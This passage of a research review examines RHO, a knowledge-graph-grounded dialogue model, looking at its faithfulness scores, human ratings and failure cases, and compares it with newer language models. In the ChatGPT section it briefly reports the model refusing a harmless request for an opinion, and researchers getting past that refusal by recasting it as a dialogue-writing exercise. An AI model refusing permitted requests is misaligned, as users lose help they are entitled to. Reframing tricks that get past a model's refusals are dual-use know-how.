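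*Graph vs. Sequence* offers some indirect evidence against that possibility. When Yang and colleagues switched between marked-up triples and sentences on OpenDialKG, BLEU-4 changed by only 0.09 to 0.53 points, depending on the model's design. Triples scored higher on faithfulness in some designs, and sentences in others. Yang and colleagues compared two ways of writing facts as text and did not test graph embeddings, so their results cannot show whether RHO's central idea works. The results do suggest that RHO's BART baseline was reasonable. Their larger version of BART, with triples as input, reached a BLEU-4 of 14.28, close to the 14.45 here, although the two studies split the data differently.

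Another useful control would replace each TransE embedding with a fixed random vector. Sharing one vector across a name's tokens might help BART treat the name as a unit, even if the vector held no information about the graph. If random vectors worked equally well, the explanation based on heterogeneity would lose much of its support.

Re-ranking adds 2.03 points on FeQA but only 0.38 on QuestEval, and it lowers BLEU-4 from 20.63 to 19.11. Ji and colleagues attribute the drop to reference replies that depart from the source, and argue that a reply closer to the source will "inevitably" be further from the reference. This plausibly explains part of the drop, but the trade-off is not inevitable, since grounding raised both FeQA and BLEU-4. The re-ranker also ignores BART's own probabilities, so it may pick less typical wording, which would lower BLEU-4 even if the reply were no more faithful.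 The paper does not test re-ranking on plain BART, so it is unclear how much of the benefit depends on grounding.

### Finding the right triples

All these scores assume that someone has already found the relevant facts. DialogGSR, which Park and colleagues built to find them automatically, ranked the annotated path first in 28.96% of cases and in the top three in 46.76%. This was the best result in their comparison, and the first-place figure was more than double that of Moon and colleagues' model. Some of the misses may be reasonable alternatives, but a complete system would often have to work with the wrong triples.

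In one of Park and colleagues' examples, a user discussing the film Friends with Benefits asks whom Mila Kunis married. An earlier system, SURGE, retrieved facts about her co-star Justin Timberlake and answered "Jennifer Lawrence". DialogGSR retrieved a triple linking Kunis to Ashton Kutcher and answered correctly. RHO's tests do not cover this type of failure. If RHO received the Timberlake facts and repeated one of them, FeQA would rate the reply as faithful even though it did not answer the question.

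DialogGSR's BLEU-4 of 5.83 and RHO's 19.11 are not comparable. Park and colleagues tested DialogGSR on a different split of the data and with a different base model, and it had to retrieve its own facts. Even EARL, which appears in both papers, has a BLEU-4 of 7.97 in Ji and colleagues' results and 2.75 in Park and colleagues'.

All the RHO scores here come from Ji and colleagues' own experiments. They published their code, so other researchers could repeat the tests and add the missing controls. Park and colleagues describe RHO in their review of earlier work but do not include it in their comparison, so their paper provides no independent check.

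## Human ratings, failed replies and larger language models

Ji and colleagues also paid people to judge whether RHO's replies were faithful. The human ratings put the systems in the same order as FeQA and QuestEval did, but they show much less benefit from re-ranking.

### The faithfulness ratings

Ji and colleagues randomly sampled 100 replies from each of four systems and showed each reply to three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers lived in Australia, the United Kingdom or the United States, and each had at least 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate of at least 95%. They read the dialogue and the triples, then marked the reply as faithful or hallucinated. For hallucinated replies, they also marked the error as intrinsic, extrinsic or both.

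The paper gives the results as percentages. With 300 ratings per system, these convert to whole numbers:

| System | Faithful | Intrinsic only | Extrinsic only | Both | Share faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 + NPH | 218 | 26 | 54 | 2 | 72.67% |
| BART + NPH | 225 | 28 | 46 | 1 | 75.00% |
| RHO without re-ranking | 242 | 23 | 32 | 3 | 80.67% |
| Full RHO | 245 | 23 | 30 | 2 | 81.67% |

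Human raters marked RHO's replies as hallucinated 55 times, compared with 82 for GPT-2 plus NPH, which is the 32.93% reduction reported in the paper's introduction. Compared with BART plus NPH, which had 75, the reduction is 26.7%. Re-ranking accounts for only three of these ratings, too few to distinguish from chance. That is a ninth of RHO's lead over GPT-2 plus NPH in the human ratings, whereas re-ranking contributed more than a quarter of its lead on FeQA.

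Most of the improvement is in extrinsic hallucination. With "both" ratings counted in each category, extrinsic errors fall from 47 with BART plus NPH to 32 with RHO, while intrinsic errors fall only from 29 to 25. Raters still found a contradiction in about 8% of their judgments of RHO.

One of the paper's percentages appears to be wrong. Ji and colleagues report that RHO reduces extrinsic hallucination by 46.74% compared with BART plus NPH, but a fall from 47 to 32 is a reduction of about 32%. They probably divided the difference by RHO's figure instead of the rival's, which gives about 46.8%. Their other two figures are a 42.85% reduction in extrinsic hallucination against GPT-2 plus NPH and a 13.66% reduction in intrinsic hallucination against BART plus NPH. Both match the table if ratings of "both" are included and the difference is divided by the rival's figure.

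The paper also describes RHO's lead over both rivals as statistically significant, with p below 0.05, but doesn't specify the test. A standard comparison of two proportions gives a p-value of about 0.009 against GPT-2 plus NPH and 0.048 against BART plus NPH. That calculation treats each system's 300 ratings as independent, but they aren't, because three raters scored each reply. If the three raters always agreed, each system would effectively have only 100 observations, and the p-values would be about 0.13 and 0.25. The appropriate values probably lie between these extremes, but the paper doesn't report how often raters agreed. A paired test might be more sensitive if every system answered the same 100 dialogues, but the paper doesn't specify whether they did.

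The ratings alone are weak evidence that RHO is better than BART plus NPH, but this is still plausible because RHO also has better automatic scores. The study left out plain BART, so it can't show how much RHO improves on its base model. It also left out the human reference replies, many of which would probably have counted as hallucinated.

In a separate test of fluency, raters compared two replies and chose the one that was smooth and grammatical, or answered "both" or "neither". RHO won 32.33% of comparisons with GPT-2 plus NPH and lost 16.00%. Against BART plus NPH it won 17.00% and lost 12.67%, with ties in the other 70.33%. This gap, 51 wins to 38 losses, could easily be due to chance. RHO's added components do not seem to have made its replies less fluent, but raters were not asked whether a reply answered the user or suited the conversation.

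### Four types of failed reply

Ji and colleagues sort RHO's failures into extrinsic hallucination, intrinsic hallucination, "no full coverage" and "unnatural connection", and print one example of each. Some of the examples point to problems in the data or in the paper's own labels rather than in RHO.

The example of extrinsic hallucination is the Windtalkers reply, in which RHO guessed that the film was science fiction. The human who wrote the reference reply called it a thriller, which the source doesn't support either, and used the triple about Nicolas Cage to recommend Knowing, another of his films. A faithful answer to the user's question would have been that the genre was unknown. Ji and colleagues blame the limited source and the many unsupported claims in the training data. They suggest filtering that data and checking replies against outside knowledge.

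The example of an intrinsic hallucination is probably not one. Two speakers are discussing the basketball player Kris Humphries, and one is glad that he doesn't play for the Minnesota Twins, a baseball team. The supplied triple is ⟨Todd Walker, Drafted, Minnesota Twins⟩. The human wrote that Walker "drags the team down", while RHO asked, "Did you know that Minnesota Twins drafted Todd Walker?" Ji and colleagues argue that the graph is wrong and the relation should be "Dragged". But the Twins did draft Walker, in 1994, and "dragged" would be an odd relation for a knowledge graph. RHO's reply is true, and it is faithful by the paper's own definition because it agrees with the triple and contradicts nothing in the dialogue.

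"No full coverage" means a reply leaves out some of the supplied facts. In the example, the assistant has just recommended the film Catwoman. One triple says that Batman is romantically involved with Catwoman, and another says that Jack Palance starred in Batman. RHO replies, "I have not seen Catwoman. Who stars in it?" Ji and colleagues count this as a failure because it leaves out the romance. It also leaves out Palance, but the human's reply, "Who is the star in Catwoman?", omits both facts too. RHO's answer is sensible, and adding either fact would have made it worse.

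RHO fails in the "unnatural connection" example. The assistant says that The Rise of Theodore Roosevelt won a Pulitzer Prize and asks whether the user would also like more modern autobiographies. The human declines and settles on the Roosevelt book. RHO instead produces "The Rise of Theodore Roosevelt has genre Autobiography" and asks for other autobiographies, just after the assistant has offered some. The first sentence copies the triple almost word for word. Ji and colleagues criticise the mechanical wording but don't mention that the triple is false. Edmund Morris wrote the book, so it is a biography. RHO's statement is faithful to the triple but untrue, and it would probably score well on FeQA.

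In the Windtalkers, Batman and Roosevelt dialogues, the annotated facts don't contain what the next speaker needs to say. Better grounding can't fix this, and re-ranking may make it worse by favouring replies that lead back to those facts. Ji and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, writing that RHO's focus on reducing hallucination sometimes reduces its flexibility and diversity. They propose a control for how closely replies follow the graph, but leave it to future work. They report the rates of extrinsic and intrinsic hallucination in the rating study, but not how common other types of failure are.

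The paper's formal list of limitations is more general. Ji and colleagues describe neural networks as "black boxes" that detect statistical patterns but not relationships such as causality, and conclude that RHO cannot fully guarantee faithful replies. They also warn that RHO could reproduce offensive or biased language from its training data, and recommend an extra processing step to address this in any public system.

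### Larger models on the same dialogues

In 2023, Ji and colleagues informally tested ChatGPT on 50 random samples from the OpenDialKG test set. In one, the user asks for an opinion of the country singer Luke Bryan, and the knowledge-graph triple lists him as the composer of "We Rode in Trucks". ChatGPT at first declined to give opinions, so the researchers reworded the request as an exercise in writing dialogue. ChatGPT then praised Bryan and named two hits, "We Rode in Trucks" and "Country Girl (Shake It for Me)".

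The second song is really Bryan's, but it came from ChatGPT's training rather than the triple, so Ji and colleagues count it as an extrinsic hallucination. They report "lots of" such additions but give no rate. ChatGPT's replies also tended to be long, and some contained several turns when the prompt asked for one.

In *Improving LLM's Attachment to External Knowledge In Dialogue Generation Tasks*, Sheikhi, Huang and Zaïane (2025) studied this reliance on internal knowledge more systematically. They tested Qwen2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters on OpenDialKG, without further training. Even the smallest are about 50 times the size of the BART model in RHO.

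Their metric, LLM-KAT, hides the object of the supplied triple, has a judge model pick the words in the reply that fill the gap, and measures how much those words overlap with the hidden object. On 759 turns, DeepSeek-7B scored 78.19 and Qwen-7B scored 85.16, against 55.59 for DialogGSR, which uses the much smaller T5-small. This comparison may be unfair to DialogGSR. The larger models received the annotated triple for each turn, whereas DialogGSR normally retrieves its own facts, and Sheikhi and colleagues don't say that they gave it the annotated triples.

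LLM-KAT measures whether a reply uses the supplied fact, which is not quite the same as faithfulness. In the Judy Davis dialogue, the triple's object is "Judy Davis", so RHO's reply, which contains her name, should score well, while the human's reply, which begins with "She", might score zero. The metric also doesn't penalize a reply for adding an unsupported film, so a model could score 100 and still hallucinate in every reply.

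Sheikhi and colleagues next replaced the names in the dialogue and triples with labels such as "Person1", so that the models could not use what they had learned in training about those people or films. Scores rose for all six models. Qwen-14B improved the most, from 83.87 to 88.91, and DeepSeek-7B the least, by 0.33 points. This suggests that knowledge from training had been leading the models to depart from the supplied facts. Some of the gain could also have come from the labels' standard form, since a reply can shorten or vary a real name and lose word overlap. An automatic rating of naturalness fell by one to four points for five of the models and rose slightly for Qwen-14B.

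Sheikhi and colleagues cite RHO but did not run it, so their results don't show whether a larger model with the triples in its prompt would beat RHO. They also collected no human ratings of faithfulness to compare with RHO's 81.67%.

### Newer models given graph facts

The most direct recent evidence comes from a simpler task, turning triples into ordinary sentences. Priyanka, Delbru and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models*, gave four recent models three worked examples in each prompt and compared them with two models fine-tuned for the task. Two other language models judged whether each output added unsupported facts, got an entity wrong or got a relation wrong. On WebNLG17, a test set of 1,862 small graphs, the share of outputs with at least one such fault was:

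| Model | Use | DeepSeek as judge | GLM as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | Prompted | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra | Prompted | 8.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | Prompted | 9.2% | 3.4% |
| Granite-4.2-30B | Prompted | 9.7% | 5.3% |
| T5-large | Fine-tuned | 17.5% | 12.1% |
| T5-Gemma2 | Fine-tuned | 23.2% | 16.4% |

The newer models look less impressive when people check their outputs. Annotators found faults in 9 of 110 outputs from Nemotron and 14 of 110 from T5-large, a difference that could be due to chance. All nine of Nemotron's faults were plausible additions that the graph did not state, while most of T5-large's were altered names or wrong relations. The automatic judges detected only one of the two models' twelve unsupported additions, so the rates in the table probably undercount these errors, which RHO calls extrinsic hallucinations. Recent models seem to contradict their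 triples much less often than older fine-tuned ones, but it is not clear that they add less unsupported information.

According to the DeepSeek judge, T5-large's failure rate also rose with graph size, from 8% on graphs of one or two triples to 26% on graphs of four or more. The prompted models' errors grew more slowly. Priyanka and colleagues turned off these models' extended reasoning or set it to the minimum, so their results may not be the best they could achieve.

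*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) tests whether models make more mistakes when a triple conflicts with what they learned in training. It uses factual, counterfactual and fictional triples based on local Czech and Slovak knowledge. Outputs for the counterfactual triples scored only 0.05 points lower than those for the factual ones on a five-point scale. With a different judge model, the effect was three to four times as large, which would still be small. Knowledge from training may interfere less here than in chat because the task is to describe the data, whereas a conversation leaves room for extra information. The small effect also means that models will mostly repeat false triples, as RHO did with the Roosevelt book.

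Error rates are much higher when a system must search a graph and work out an answer. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations for Large Language Model-based Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, had annotators check answers from three such systems on three sets of questions, with Qwen2.5-7B as the language model. On average, 29.65% of responses contained a claim that conflicted with the facts or the retrieved triples, or was supported by neither. In one case, the system had to name a business conference sponsored by a company called PLS Inc. According to the triples, the answer was MarketMakers, but the model chose Dealmakers Expo because the name sounded like a business event. Replacing Qwen2.5-7B with the much larger Qwen3-235B raised the average share of exactly correct answers from about 61% to 69%.

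Sawczyn, Bielak and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *KG-Guard*, report even higher figures for Llama-4-Scout, with 46% to 63% of its answer entries wrong on three test sets. They count any answer that doesn't match the reference answers as hallucinated, even when the search never retrieved the right entity, so these rates combine search failures with misuse of the facts and are not comparable with RHO's ratings. KG-Guard is a small graph network that flags doubtful answers and sends them back to the language model for another attempt, much as Neural Path Hunter's critic flagged entities for repair. KG-Guard raised F1, which balances missing and incorrect answers, by 13.0 to 14.5 points.

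The published figures are less helpful for stronger proprietary models. Sarabadani, Rahsepar Fard and Jeirani (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Heterogeneous Cognitive and Biomedical Knowledge Graphs*, tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.0 Pro, Llama 3, Qwen and BioGPT on 150 questions. Without a graph, hallucination rates ranged from 7% for GPT-5.1 to 30% for BioGPT. They state that access to a graph lowered the rate for every model but don't give the lower rates. GPT-5.1's exact accuracy on questions requiring several hops rose from 80% to 88% when it could query the graph.

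Sui, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?*, measured truth rather than faithfulness. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B for paragraph-length answers, split each answer into separate claims and checked them against Wikipedia. Supplying a relevant sub-graph raised the share of supported claims by 19 to 23 percentage points for every model. GPT-4o's share rose from 55.34% to 75.33%. In a second check, based on Google searches, it rose from 82.47% to 90.83%. With the graph, about 25% of GPT-4o's claims were therefore unsupported according to the first check, and about 9% according to the second.

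Sui and colleagues also deliberately damaged the graphs by deleting, redirecting or relabelling connections. Graph facts generally still helped when the damage was moderate. Once about half the connections were corrupted, models given separate triples or paths did worse than a model reasoning without any graph, while models given connected sub-graphs were less affected.
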